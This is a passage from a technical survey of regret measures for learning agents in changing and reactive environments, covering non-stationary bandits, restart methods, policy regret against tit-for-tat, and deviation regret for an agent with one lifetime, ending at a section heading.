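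To set the length of a batch or window, an agent needs an estimate of the budget, which it rarely has in an unfamiliar world. Not knowing the budget can increase regret even without noise, because a machine the agent has stopped playing may improve without the agent observing it. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) considers a family of noise-free problems in which one machine improves at an unknown time, and proves that no single policy can do as well on all of them as it could have done with the right budget for each. With *A* machines, the loss is at least of order $(T/A)^{1/4}$.

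### Change tests that need no budget

An agent could avoid guessing the budget by restarting only when it has evidence of a change. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) introduces MASTER, a procedure that adds this ability to an existing learning algorithm. MASTER also applies to reinforcement learning, where the agent chooses a policy for each episode instead of a machine for each round.

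The base algorithm has to produce an optimistic estimate, a number that in a stationary world is at least as high as the reward of the best policy. MASTER then works as follows:

1. It divides time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, and starts a copy of the base algorithm for each whole block.
2. Within a block it also schedules fresh copies for shorter stretches at random. In a block of 1,024 rounds, for example, each stretch of 16 rounds gets its own copy with a probability of about one in eight.
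3. When several copies overlap, the one with the shortest stretch acts and learns while the others pause.
4. If a copy's average reward clearly exceeds the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block, some policy must have become better than before, and MASTER restarts everything.
5. If the average reward in the block falls clearly below what the estimates promised, the current policy must have become worse, and MASTER also restarts.

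The short copies are there to find improvements. A learner that settled on A long ago rarely tries B, so it wouldn't detect B getting better. A fresh copy hasn't settled on an action yet, so it tries them all again.

Wei and Luo stated a regret bound for MASTER of order $\sqrt{LT}$, where *L* is the number of stationary periods, or of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt{T}$, whichever is smaller. They noted that in reinforcement learning, fixed restarts, windows and discounting reach at best $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, even if the agent knows *L*. With ten stationary periods in a million rounds, $\sqrt{LT}$ is about 3,200 and $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ is about 21,500.

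Later papers found problems with these results. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) showed that MASTER's tests are ineffective for horizons up to at least 1.24 billion rounds, so in practice it restarts more or less at random. In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) found an error in the proof. The proof treats the random schedule of copies as independent of when a block ends, but a block ends when a test raises an alarm, and that depends on which copies ran. They doubt the error can be easily fixed. The bound may still be true, but it currently has no valid proof. Gerogiannis et al. propose a competing method, but readers can check the error without relying on their experiments.

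### Lower bounds and recent results in reinforcement learning

Change is more expensive in reinforcement learning than in bandits, because an agent must relearn where its actions lead as well as what they earn. Gerogiannis and colleagues proved the first lower bound for MDPs that change abruptly and stay fixed in between. With *S* states, *A* actions, *H* steps per episode, *N* changes and *T* episodes, every algorithm has dynamic regret of at least order

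$$\sqrt{S A H^3 N T}$$

in some environment. Take 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps per episode and 10 changes in a million episodes. The formula gives about 1.8 million, or 1.8 per episode, in which the agent can earn at most 20. Four times as many changes would double the regret.

Their own method, DARLING, matches this bound up to logarithmic factors without knowing the number of changes. It separates change detection from learning. In occasional probing episodes, the agent acts at random and uses the results only to test whether average rewards or transition probabilities have changed. If a test signals a change, the learner restarts from scratch. The proof assumes that changes are far enough apart for the tests to work and that random actions reach every state with some minimum probability. In simulations on ten small benchmarks, some with hundreds of changes in 50,000 episodes, DARLING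 collected more reward than every competing method, although most of the benchmarks violated these assumptions.

*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents DAL, a related method for bandits. DAL regularly replays a small set of actions chosen so that any relevant change shows up in at least one of them. Its guarantees match or improve on the best known guarantees for every type of bandit the paper considers, again provided that changes are detectable and well separated.

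Changes in rewards and changes in transitions may need separate accounting. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each its own variation budget. In tasks where an agent has to reach a goal at the lowest cost, Chen and Luo (2022), in *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, proved a lower bound that depends on

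$$\Delta_c + B^2\,\Delta_P$$

where $\Delta_c$ is the total change in costs, $\Delta_P$ the total change in transition probabilities, and *B* the highest expected cost of reaching the goal from any state under the best policy. If *B* is 10, a unit of change in transitions weighs a hundred times as much as a unit of change in costs. One of their algorithms accordingly discards its cost estimates and its transition estimates on two different schedules.

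### Bounded change and recoverable states

All of these guarantees make average dynamic regret vanish only if the amount or number of changes grows more slowly than time. An agent can't verify this in advance, because an environment that has changed little for a million rounds may change a lot in the next thousand. A bound that depends on the total change over the whole run then grows too.

The results for reinforcement learning also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In the episodic setting, the environment resets after each episode. A robot that breaks its arm in one episode has a working arm in the next, so it loses at most one episode's reward by trying random actions. An agent with a single lifetime gets no reset, so trying random actions might end its run.

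Wei and Luo extend MASTER to a setting without resets, but they assume communicating MDPs, in which the agent can always return to a state it has left. Their bound also gains an extra term of order $T^{3/4}$, about 32,000 for a million steps, unless the algorithm is given either the diameter (the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect) or the amount by which the environment changes. The flaw in the proof affects this extension too. A variation budget does not protect against irreversible harm, because it measures how much the environment's rules change, and an agent can ruin its position while the rules stay the same.

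### Whether there is a target to track

Dynamic regret assumes there is a changing best action that the agent should have followed. Kumar and colleagues object that continual learning often has no such target. They consider a target useful if an agent that knew it could act on it with little computation and earn a satisfactory reward, and if an agent can learn about it in reasonable time. Regret measured against other targets is meaningless. For example, if the target includes all future observations, even an optimal agent's average regret never approaches zero.

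The coin-toss world supports the objection. No agent could distinguish it from a stationary world in which each machine pays with probability one half and exactly one pays in any round. Under that description the machines are equally good, there is nothing to learn, and expected dynamic regret is zero. If we instead say that the best machine can change every round, dynamic regret is half a unit a round, even though the payouts and the agent's behaviour are the same. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) reports a similar problem in bandits that get closer and closer to stationary, where the dynamic regret of an optimal agent approaches 0.1*T*.

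High dynamic regret therefore doesn't prove that an agent learns badly, and the objection holds against using it as an absolute score. The objection is weaker against using it to compare agents. If two agents face the same payouts, the comparator's total is the same for both, so their ranking depends only on the rewards they earned. Kumar and colleagues propose judging agents by long-run average reward within a limit on computation, which also ranks them but doesn't show how much room for improvement remains.

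Switching regret partly answers that question. A comparator with nine switches in a million rounds can gain very little from fair coin tosses, so a large regret against it suggests that the agent missed a lasting pattern. Someone still has to choose the number of switches and the list of actions, and neither choice is obvious for an agent with open-ended options.

The comparison between agents also fails against an adaptive adversary, because the two agents no longer face the same payouts, so the comparator's total does not cancel.

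## Regret in repeated games, and when the environment reacts to the agent

Game theory has long dealt with environments that react, because a player's environment consists largely of other players. Its best-known standard of good play is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one player wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy limits a player's losses against any opponent. In other games, an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee this. Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play*, therefore propose judging players by the play that actually occurred. A player meets their standard, called hindsight rationality, if no systematic change to the player's past play, out of a chosen set of changes, would have produced a better result for that player.

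### Deviations

Such a change is called a deviation. It acts on strategies, where a strategy is a complete plan for one play of the game. Let $\pi_t$ be the agent's strategy in round *t*, $\sigma_t$ the strategies of the other players, and *u* the agent's expected payoff. The agent's regret for not having applied a deviation φ (phi) over *T* rounds is

$$\rho_T(\phi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(\phi(\pi_t),\sigma_t)-u(\pi_t,\sigma_t)\big]$$

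An algorithm is hindsight rational, or "no-regret", for a set of deviations if its average regret relative to the best deviation in the set tends to zero or below as the number of rounds grows.

An external deviation replaces every strategy with one fixed strategy, which gives the external regret of the bandit problem. An internal deviation replaces only one strategy with another, wherever it occurs. A swap deviation may replace each strategy with a different one.

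The larger sets reveal mistakes that external regret does not detect. Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds on three machines. In 50 rounds it plays A while only C pays 1, and in the other 50 it plays B while only B pays 1. The agent earns 50. Always playing B or always playing C would also have earned 50, so the agent's external regret is zero. But A was the wrong choice every time the agent played it, and the internal deviation "play C whenever you played A" would have earned 100.

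Games with successive decisions allow deviations that change only part of a strategy. In one of Morrill and colleagues' examples, two friends get nothing unless they attend the same event, and one of them can first upgrade both seats for free. They have always met, half the time at each event, but never with the upgrade. The friend who could have upgraded has averaged 1.5, and would have averaged 2.5 by upgrading and otherwise acting as before. An external deviation must also pick the same event every time, so it misses half the meetings and averages no more than 1.5. In another game, the player gets 1 for choosing "in" twice and 0 otherwise. If the player has always planned "out" for both decisions, changing only one gains nothing, but an external deviation can change both and earn 1.

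Swap deviations cover all these cases, but checking them takes a lot of computation. A game with ten yes-or-no decision points has 1,024 strategies, and therefore 1,024 external deviations and about a million internal ones. *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm whose computation depends on which deviations it must guard against. In the paper's benchmark games, guarding against stronger sets of deviations typically led to better play.

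### Mediated equilibria and what repetition supplies

Hindsight rationality is defined for one player at a time, but it also has a consequence for all the players together, which can be described using mediated equilibria. A mediated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of strategies. A neutral mediator draws a combination from it and privately recommends to each player their part, and no player can gain by applying any deviation in their allowed set to the recommendations. The equilibrium is called a coarse correlated equilibrium when the sets contain external deviations, and a correlated equilibrium when they contain swap deviations.

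The record of past rounds can serve as the distribution, so the players don't need a real mediator. A player's gain from deviating is then exactly its average regret. If every player's average regret goes to zero, their joint play approaches a mediated equilibrium, even if they don't know each other's payoffs.

In a variant of rock-paper-scissors by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and in a tie both get −1. Players who choose independently and at random win a third of the time and average −1/3. Learning algorithms tend to do better, because they fall into a cycle that avoids ties and visits the other six combinations equally often, which gives each player an average of 0. This is a correlated equilibrium. When one player is due to play rock, for instance, the other plays paper or scissors with equal chance. Rock and scissors then both average 0 and paper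 averages −1, so the first player can't gain by switching.

These results depend on repetition. The agent plays the same game every round, so it could have followed a fixed alternative such as "play C throughout". Each round also starts from the same position, as after a reset, so payoffs from different rounds are comparable. The sequence is also long enough that early mistakes have little effect on the average payoff.

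Adaptive adversaries still make regret difficult to use when a game is repeated. The formula accounts for replies within a round, because the other players' strategies include them, but it holds $\sigma_t$ fixed even if the agent's play in earlier rounds provoked it.

### External regret against tit-for-tat

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much this can matter. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent plays repeatedly against tit-for-tat, a rule that cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move.

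An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 104 over 100 rounds. To calculate its external regret, we hold tit-for-tat's moves fixed at one cooperation and 99 defections. Cooperating against those moves would have earned 3 in total, so defection looks like the best action and external regret is zero. But if the agent had cooperated throughout, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the agent would have earned 3 a round, or 300 in total.

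External regret ignores how tit-for-tat would react to defection, so it penalises the better agent. An agent that always cooperates earns 300 over a hundred rounds, but defecting against the same hundred cooperative moves would have earned 500, so its external regret is 200. Against either of tit-for-tat's moves, defection scores 1 or 2 more than cooperation in that round. An agent can therefore have sublinear external regret only if the share of rounds in which it cooperates tends to zero, which brings its average payoff down towards 1.

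An algorithm can lower its regret by earning more, or by causing the environment to react in a way that makes the alternatives look equally bad. Arora and colleagues describe the second as a way of cheating.

### Policy regret

Their remedy is policy regret, which compares the agent with an alternative followed from the start, with the environment reacting to that alternative. Let $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the reward in round *t* when it may depend on all actions so far. External regret and policy regret against the best constant action are then

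$$\text{external:}\quad \max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

$$\text{policy:}\quad \max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a,\dots,a,a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

If the agent chooses at random, expected rewards take the place of actual ones. The formulas differ only in the history that precedes the alternative action. Against an oblivious adversary, past actions have no effect and the two regrets are equal. Against tit-for-tat over 100 rounds they rank agents in nearly opposite ways:

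| Agent | Earned | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Alternates, cooperating first | 253 | 51 | 47 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |

### Why no learner can guarantee low policy regret

Arora and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear against every adaptive adversary. The proof needs only the agent's first action:

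1. Take any agent. Among its *K* possible first actions, at least one has a probability of 1/*K* or more. Call this action *y*.
2. Build an environment in which the first round pays nothing. If the first action was *y*, every action pays 0 from then on. Otherwise every action pays 1 from then on.
3. The agent starts with *y* with probability at least 1/*K* and then loses all *T* − 1 later rewards. Any constant action other than *y* would have earned them.
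4. Its expected policy regret is therefore at least (*T* − 1)/*K*, which grows in proportion to *T*.

External regret is zero in this environment, because after the first round all actions pay the same.

*Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that fixes two environments in advance, which avoids the possible objection that it is unfair to build the environment around the agent. The first action has to be 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, and the agent can't tell beforehand which one it is in. If it picks 1 with probability *p*, its regret is *p*(*T* − 1) where 0 is required and (1 − *p*)(*T* − 1) where 1 is required, so the larger of the two is at least (*T* − 1)/2. Better learning can't help, because the agent gets information about which environment it is in only after the irreversible first action.

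An environment can defeat a particular algorithm even when no step is irreversible. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that runs its own copy of Exp3 and sets the loss of each action equal to the probability that Exp3 gives it. Exp3 then drifts towards choosing uniformly and, with two actions, loses about 0.5 a round. If an agent always chose the same action, whichever it was, its average loss would approach zero.

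### Environments with a short memory

The guarantee becomes possible if each reward depends only on the current action and the *m* before it. Arora and colleagues call such an adversary *m*-memory-bounded. Tit-for-tat has a memory of one round, as does an environment that subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent switches actions.

For such environments, they convert an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret. The new algorithm divides time into batches of τ (tau) rounds, plays a single action throughout each batch, and gives the original algorithm only the batch's average reward. After the first *m* rounds of a batch, all the actions that still affect the reward are the same, so the reward equals what the agent would have received if it had always played that action.

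When the bandit algorithm plays against tit-for-tat in batches of ten rounds, a cooperative batch averages 3.0 per round after another cooperative batch and 2.7 after a defecting one. A defecting batch averages 1.4 after a cooperative batch and 1.0 after another defecting one. The algorithm can therefore learn that cooperation gives a higher payoff, which it could never learn from single rounds.

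If the original algorithm has regret *R*(*J*) after *J* rounds, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

$$\tau\,R(T/\tau)+\frac{mT}{\tau}+\tau$$

The first term covers learning from *T*/τ batches, the second the rounds at the start of each batch when the environment still remembers the previous one, and the third an unfinished batch at the end. Longer batches increase the first term and reduce the second. Exp3 has regret of order $\sqrt{J}$, and the best balance is a batch length of order $T^{1/3}$, which gives policy regret of order

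$$T^{2/3}$$

With two actions, a memory of one round and a total of a million rounds, batches of 47 rounds give a regret bound of about 43,000, or 0.04 per round. The algorithm doesn't need the memory length *m* as an input, although the bound grows with *m*. Arora and colleagues left open whether a better rate was possible. Kim and colleagues cite a 2014 proof that the $T^{2/3}$ rate can't be improved in general for an agent that sees only its own rewards.

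Constant actions are a weak comparator, however. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) describes an environment with two actions in which playing the same action twice in a row incurs a loss of 1. An agent that never changes its action loses *T* − 1 over *T* rounds. Its policy regret is zero because the other constant action would lose just as much, even though alternating would lose nothing. The paper therefore compares the agent with every possible sequence of actions. With this comparator, the agent may be unable to learn efficiently even if the environment's memory is bounded. If a two-action environment gives a reward only after a secret sequence of 20 actions, the agent may have to search through about a million sequences.

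Suppose an action's reward depends only on how often the agent has played it in the last *m* rounds, as when viewers tire of a genre. With *K* actions, an agent can then keep its regret against the best sequence of actions over *T* rounds to order $mK\sqrt{T}$, leaving out logarithmic factors.

### Opponents who are learning too

Low external regret can be enough to ensure low policy regret if the other player also learns. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) confirm that in some settings no play keeps both kinds of regret low. But when the opponent has its own payoffs and uses a no-regret algorithm from a wide class, an agent using an algorithm from the same class achieves both. In these games, every sequence of play with vanishing external regret also has vanishing policy regret, though play with vanishing policy regret does not always have vanishing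 external regret.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why regret depends on the opponent. A no-regret opponent ends up defecting almost always, whatever the agent does, because defection earns it more points in every round. An agent that always cooperated would average close to 0 against it, so an agent that always defects has no regret by either standard. Tit-for-tat is not a no-regret algorithm, because against a partner who always cooperates it gives up 2 points a round by not defecting.

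The result doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Two learners who reach mutual defection have no policy regret, yet each earns 1 a round when both could have earned 3. We can also infer little from it about environments such as a machine, a market or a workspace, which don't minimise regret of their own.

### Separating bad choices from bad histories

Policy regret is one number, and a large value doesn't show what went wrong. Kim and colleagues divide it up for systems built on language models. Their example is a coding agent that chooses a prompt and a set of model weights before each task. The code it has written stays in the workspace, so each choice inherits the results of earlier ones. The comparator is the best single pair of prompt and weights, used from the start with its own history. They measure losses, such as failed tasks, and split the excess over this comparator into three parts:

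- Selection regret compares the system's choices with the best candidate available to it, judging each candidate on the history it would have produced if used throughout.
- Restriction is the gap between the best candidate available to the system and the best pair overall. It is positive if, for example, the system may change only its prompt.
- The state effect is the difference between the loss on the actual history and the loss those same choices would have had on their own histories. It may be a benefit or a harm.

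Policy regret is the sum of selection regret and the state effect. In the table above, the alternating player cooperates 50 times and defects 50 times. If each action had followed a history of only that action, the cooperations would have earned 3 each and the defections 1 each, for a total of 200. Constant cooperation earns 300, so the player's selection regret is 100. The player earned 253, which is 53 more than 200, because tit-for-tat copied its previous move and so cooperated whenever it defected. Subtracting this 53 from the selection regret leaves a policy regret of 47.

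Kim and colleagues also construct a system with zero external regret and policy regret of *T* − 1. The system's first choice puts it permanently in either a good state, where it loses nothing, or a bad state, where it loses 1 every round. If it chooses wrongly, it loses *T* − 1, and so does every candidate evaluated from the bad state. Switching to the right candidate in the second round would not reduce the loss. In the split, selection regret is therefore zero and the state effect is *T* − 1.

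When past choices affect only a limited number of later rounds, switching less often can reduce the state effect. Kim and colleagues compare a "lazy" selector, which usually keeps its current choice, with one that redraws its choice every round from the same probabilities. In a simulation of 4,096 rounds where recent switching added 0.2 to the loss, both had selection regret of 145, but the state effect was 4 for the lazy selector and 446 for the other. When recent switching instead reduced the loss by 0.2, the lazy selector did worse by 441.

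They then tested Qwen3.5-9B, a language model, on turning questions in English into database queries. The candidates combined six prompts with four sets of weights, the original model and three fine-tuned versions, and the researchers repeated the fine-tuning three times. The Spider benchmark has 1,034 separate questions, so no history carries over. SParC has 1,203 questions in 422 dialogues, and the model's earlier queries stay in view until a dialogue ends. After each question, the selector learned how every candidate would have done. The table gives average numbers of failures:

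| Benchmark and selector | Selection regret | Restriction | State effect | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, prompts only | 8.9 | 51.3 | 0 | 359.9 |
| Spider, prompts and weights | 15.4 | 0 | 0 | 315.0 |
| SParC, fresh draw each time | 26.1 | 0 | −2.0 | 489.8 |
| SParC, lazy | 26.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 492.2 |

On Spider, the selector with the lower selection regret failed about 45 more questions because its candidates were weaker, even though it chose well among them. If the evaluation had reported only regret within each candidate set, the worse system would have looked better.

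On SParC, the lazy selector switched about 12 times and the other selector about 1,145 times, but the difference of 2.4 failures between them is only about one and a half times its standard error. No dialogue had more than five turns and each began with an empty history, so the experiment couldn't have revealed lasting damage, and its result is weak evidence about state effects in general.

Learning itself helped only modestly. On Spider, a single candidate chosen on development data and then frozen failed 309.3 questions, fewer than the learning selector. When the selector received only the results of its own choices, as it would in ordinary use, it failed 24.3 more questions than the best fixed pair. A pair picked at random and kept throughout failed 26.6 more than the best fixed pair.

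### An attainable standard and an unattainable one

An agent can achieve low external regret against an adaptive adversary and still defect permanently or fail to recognize that it has ruined its position. Policy regret measures how much better the agent could have done by acting differently from the start, which is usually what we want to know. No algorithm can keep policy regret low in every environment, and existing guarantees depend on how long the agent's actions continue to affect the environment's responses.

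An agent often can't check that assumption safely. Suppose its partner in the prisoner's dilemma has cooperated so far. The partner may always cooperate, in which case the agent should defect and collect 5 a round, or it may defect forever once the agent defects. The agent can tell which only by defecting. If it first defects in round *s*, its policy regret is 2(*s* − 1) with the forgiving partner and at least 2(*T* − *s*) − 2 with the unforgiving one. Over 100 rounds, one of these regrets is at least 98, whichever round the agent chooses.

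A large policy regret in such a case does not show that the agent reasoned badly, since every other agent would have faced the same gamble. An agent with one lifetime is worse off, because it also lacks the repeated rounds that make low external regret attainable. Elelimy and colleagues address this with deviation regret, which does not require repetition.

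## Deviation regret: a reformulation for an agent with one lifetime

Elelimy and colleagues trace the difficulty to an assumption that runs through reinforcement learning, namely that an agent can try again. They list four foundations of the field that depend on this assumption, and propose a replacement for each:

| | Usual foundation | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the world | Markov decision process | History process |
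| Product of learning | Fixed artifacts, such as a best policy | Behaviour that keeps responding to experience |
| Measure of success | Expected sum of rewards | Deviation regret |
| Test environments | Episodes that end in a reset | Environments without resets or an obvious Markov state |

They develop the history process and deviation regret in detail, and only outline the other two.

### The argument against the four foundations

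Elelimy and colleagues start from the worlds in which an agent needs continual learning, which change unpredictably or are too large for the agent to represent. They argue that an agent in such a world can't count on returning to an earlier state, just as a reader can't return to the state of not having read a sentence. Researchers who use MDPs usually assume that an agent can return, for example because every state is reachable from every other. In an earlier version of the paper, Elelimy and colleagues explain that they object to these assumptions more than to MDPs themselves. Adding hidden information to an MDP would therefore not answer their objection.

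The other foundations then fail too. If no policy within the agent's capacity remains best permanently, learning has no final product. Estimating an expected sum of rewards requires either many runs from the same starting state or a world in which the starting state makes no difference. Neither is available to an agent with one lifetime. Episodic benchmarks hide both problems because each reset starts a new run. Researchers usually split even environments that could continue indefinitely, such as the game Minecraft, into episodes for training.

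Elelimy and colleagues add that the four foundations support each other. A researcher who wants a best policy needs a model in which one exists and a benchmark in which an agent can find it, so it's hard to replace one foundation alone.

The argument's weakest step is inferring that an agent can't return to earlier states because its history never recurs. A thermostat's history never recurs either, but an error yesterday doesn't limit the temperatures it can reach tomorrow. A measure of performance should reflect whether past actions limit future rewards, which depends on the environment. So the argument is strong for a robot that can break, but weak for a forecaster whose predictions don't affect anything.

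### Whether average reward is enough

Many researchers would accept most of this and keep a simpler measure, the average reward per step over an unlimited future. Kumar and colleagues define it for a policy π as

$$\bar r_\pi=\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_1+R_2+\dots+R_T\mid\pi]}{T}$$

The definition uses the limit inferior (lim inf) because the average may keep oscillating, and the lim inf is the lowest level it keeps returning to. The definition does not require an MDP, since the rewards may depend on the whole history.

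*Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) calls average reward well suited to continual reinforcement learning because it avoids the short-sightedness of discounting. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) argues that, even with discounting, the natural objective for a task without episodes ranks policies by average reward. Averaging the discounted values of states, weighted by how often the policy visits them, gives $\bar r_\pi/(1-\gamma)$. With γ = 0.9, every policy's score is ten times its average reward, so discounting doesn't change which policy ranks highest.

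Elelimy and colleagues reply that if the environment is not communicating, a high average may show only that the agent was lucky to end up in a good region. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, distinguish unichain from multichain MDPs. In a unichain MDP, every fixed policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states, so its average reward is the same from every starting state. In a multichain MDP, there may be several such sets, and the agent stays in whichever one it enters. The average reward still exists, but it depends on where the agent starts.

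So average reward is well defined in these worlds, and the dispute is about how to interpret it. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) criticizes discounting because its solutions can depend on the starting state. In a multichain world, average reward can depend on the starting state too. An agent's average reward then reflects both how well it learned and the consequences of early steps that it may have had no way to judge.

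Riemer and colleagues assume a unichain environment. They suggest making any problem fit by adding a tiny constant ε to all transition probabilities, which they say changes each policy's average reward by an amount of order ε. This bound doesn't hold in a world with a permanent trap. For example, suppose a robot earns 1 a step while it works and 0 once it has broken for good. A careful policy that never breaks it averages 1. Adding ε turns this into a different problem, in which every mistake is eventually undone. Breakage and spontaneous repair are now equally likely under the careful policy, so the robot is broken half the time and the average drops to 0.5, however small ε is.

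Average reward can also be slow to measure. The mixing time is how long an agent takes to settle into its long-run pattern of visits to states. Riemer and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of problems, the mixing time grows at least as fast as some power of the number of states, so one lifetime may be too short to measure the average. Average reward is also a limit, so no finite stretch of behaviour affects it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that wastes its first 10,000 steps gets the same score as an otherwise identical agent that doesn't. They suspect that this rarely matters in continual learning, where slow learners keep losing reward.

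Behdin and colleagues agree with Elelimy and colleagues on the choice of measure. They note that many production systems have irreversible failures, shutdowns, or users who leave for good. Where the environment lets agents recover, average reward is simpler and also ranks agents.

### History processes and worlds

A history process is the most general kind of environment, in which each observation may depend on the whole history and no history has to recur. Elelimy and colleagues make stronger assumptions about the agent's goal, namely that the reward depends only on the latest action and observation and that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards.

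Even with so few assumptions, Elelimy and colleagues can make claims about learning because they judge it in hindsight, as bandit theory does. The regret bound for Exp3, for example, guarantees good performance only relative to the payouts that occurred.

To apply this to a single lifetime, they treat each moment as the start of a new environment. If *h* is the history so far and *h′* anything that follows it, the world the agent now faces is

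$$e_h(h',a)=e(hh',a)$$

The right side is the original environment after the combined history, and the left side describes the same thing as an environment that begins now. In this description, a robot that has just broken its arm enters a world where its arm has always been broken. An agent passes through a sequence of such worlds over its life, and its own actions help create them. Elelimy and colleagues propose to judge the agent by how well adapted it is to these worlds.

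### The formula

In a repeated game, each new play gives a player another opportunity to apply a deviation. For an agent with one lifetime, each world takes the place of a new play. Let $R_i$ be the reward at step *i*, and let $G_t$ now include only the next *H* rewards:

$$G_t=\sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1}\gamma^{\,i-t}R_i$$

The deviation regret for a deviation φ over *T* steps is then

$$\rho_T(\phi)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[G_t\mid\phi(\sigma),h_{t-1}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[G_t\mid\sigma,h_{t-1}\big]\Big)$$

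- $h_{t-1}$ is the history that the agent had actually accumulated before step *t*. Both expectations start from it, so rewards the agent has already collected cancel out.
- σ (sigma) is the agent's learning rule. The second expectation, the agent return, is what the agent can expect over the next *H* steps if it carries on as it is.
- φ(σ) is the same learning rule with the deviation applied to every policy it selects. The first expectation, the deviation return, is what the agent could expect with that change in force for *H* steps.
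- The discount factor γ starts afresh in each world, so a world late in life counts as much as an early one.
- *H* is the evaluation horizon. It should be long enough for discounting to make the rewards beyond it negligible.

An agent minimises deviation regret for a set of deviations if its regret for each deviation tends to zero. The simplest set contains external deviations, which here compare the agent with a fixed policy.

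If *H* is 1 and the agent has only one state, external deviations give the average external regret of the bandit problem. A longer horizon changes the result when the environment reacts to the agent. The agent that always defects against tit-for-tat, now with a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a long horizon, earns 1 a round, a discounted total of 10. If it began to cooperate, it would earn 0 in the first round, because tit-for-tat is about to copy its last defection, and 3 in every later round, a discounted total of 27. Its deviation regret is therefore 17 in each world after the first round, whereas its external regret was zero. Cooperating earns more whenever γ is above 1/3.

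If the partner never forgives a defection, unlike tit-for-tat, a defector would gain nothing by cooperating from then on. It therefore has no deviation regret, although it would have earned far more by cooperating from the start. Deviation regret includes the environment's reactions over the next *H* steps but not the rewards that earlier actions have already made unattainable, while policy regret includes both.

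### Estimating the regret from one life

The agent return is easy to estimate because the agent collects those rewards. The deviation return is harder because it depends on actions the agent may not have taken. Elelimy and colleagues estimate it by importance sampling, which Exp3 also uses to correct for machines it rarely plays. If the deviation always chooses an action that the agent chooses with probability 0.1, the reward is multiplied by ten when the agent takes that action and counted as zero otherwise.

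Over *H* steps, the corrections multiply. If $\pi_i$ is the agent's policy at step *i* and $a_i$ the action it took, the weight for the window that begins at step *t* is

$$W_t=\prod_{i=t}^{t+H-1}\frac{\Pr(a_i\mid\phi(\pi_i))}{\Pr(a_i\mid\pi_i)}$$

and the estimated regret is

$$\hat\rho_T(\phi)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(W_tG_t-G_t\big)$$

The paper's pseudocode subtracts the other way round. The order here follows its definition and its appendix.

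Elelimy and colleagues prove that this estimator is consistent for any environment and any finite horizon if the agent gives every action a probability of at least some fixed *c* > 0 at every step. This means that as the agent's life gets longer, the probability that the estimate lies within any chosen distance of the true deviation regret approaches 1. Histories don't have to recur, because each window's estimate has an expected error of zero given the history before it, and these errors tend to cancel out over a long life.

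The published proof has a small gap here. It assumes the errors are independent enough to add up one step at a time, but successive windows share rewards, so their errors are correlated. Grouping windows that don't overlap fixes this, and the theorem still holds, though the guarantee then requires about *H* times as much data.

The amount of data is the main problem. A weight can be as large as $c^{-H}$:

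| Lowest action probability *c* | *H* = 5 | *H* = 10 | *H* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 1,024 | 1 million |
| 0.2 | 3,125 | 9.8 million | 95 trillion |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 10 billion | 100 billion billion |

Suppose a deviation always picks an action that the agent takes only a tenth of the time. With *c* = 0.1 and *H* = 10, one window in ten billion contains ten matching actions in a row. The estimate for the deviation stays at zero until such a window occurs, and that window then gets a weight of ten billion. With rewards between −1 and 1, the paper's bound guarantees an error below 0.1 with 95% probability only after about $7\times10^{24}$ steps, not including the correction for overlapping windows.

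These are worst cases. If the deviation multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1.1, the weight after ten steps is at most 2.6. A deviation that changes the policy in a single state affects the weight only when the agent is in that state. The estimator is therefore practical for small changes and short horizons. It is nearly useless for estimating whether a very different policy would have led to better results later, which people evaluating a failing agent often want to know.

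A second theorem covers an infinite horizon when γ is below 1. The proof cuts the horizon off at a length that grows very slowly with the agent's age, about $\ln T/(4|\ln c|)$ steps, ignoring constants. After a trillion steps of experience, the cut-off for *c* = 0.1 is three steps.

### STAY and SWITCH

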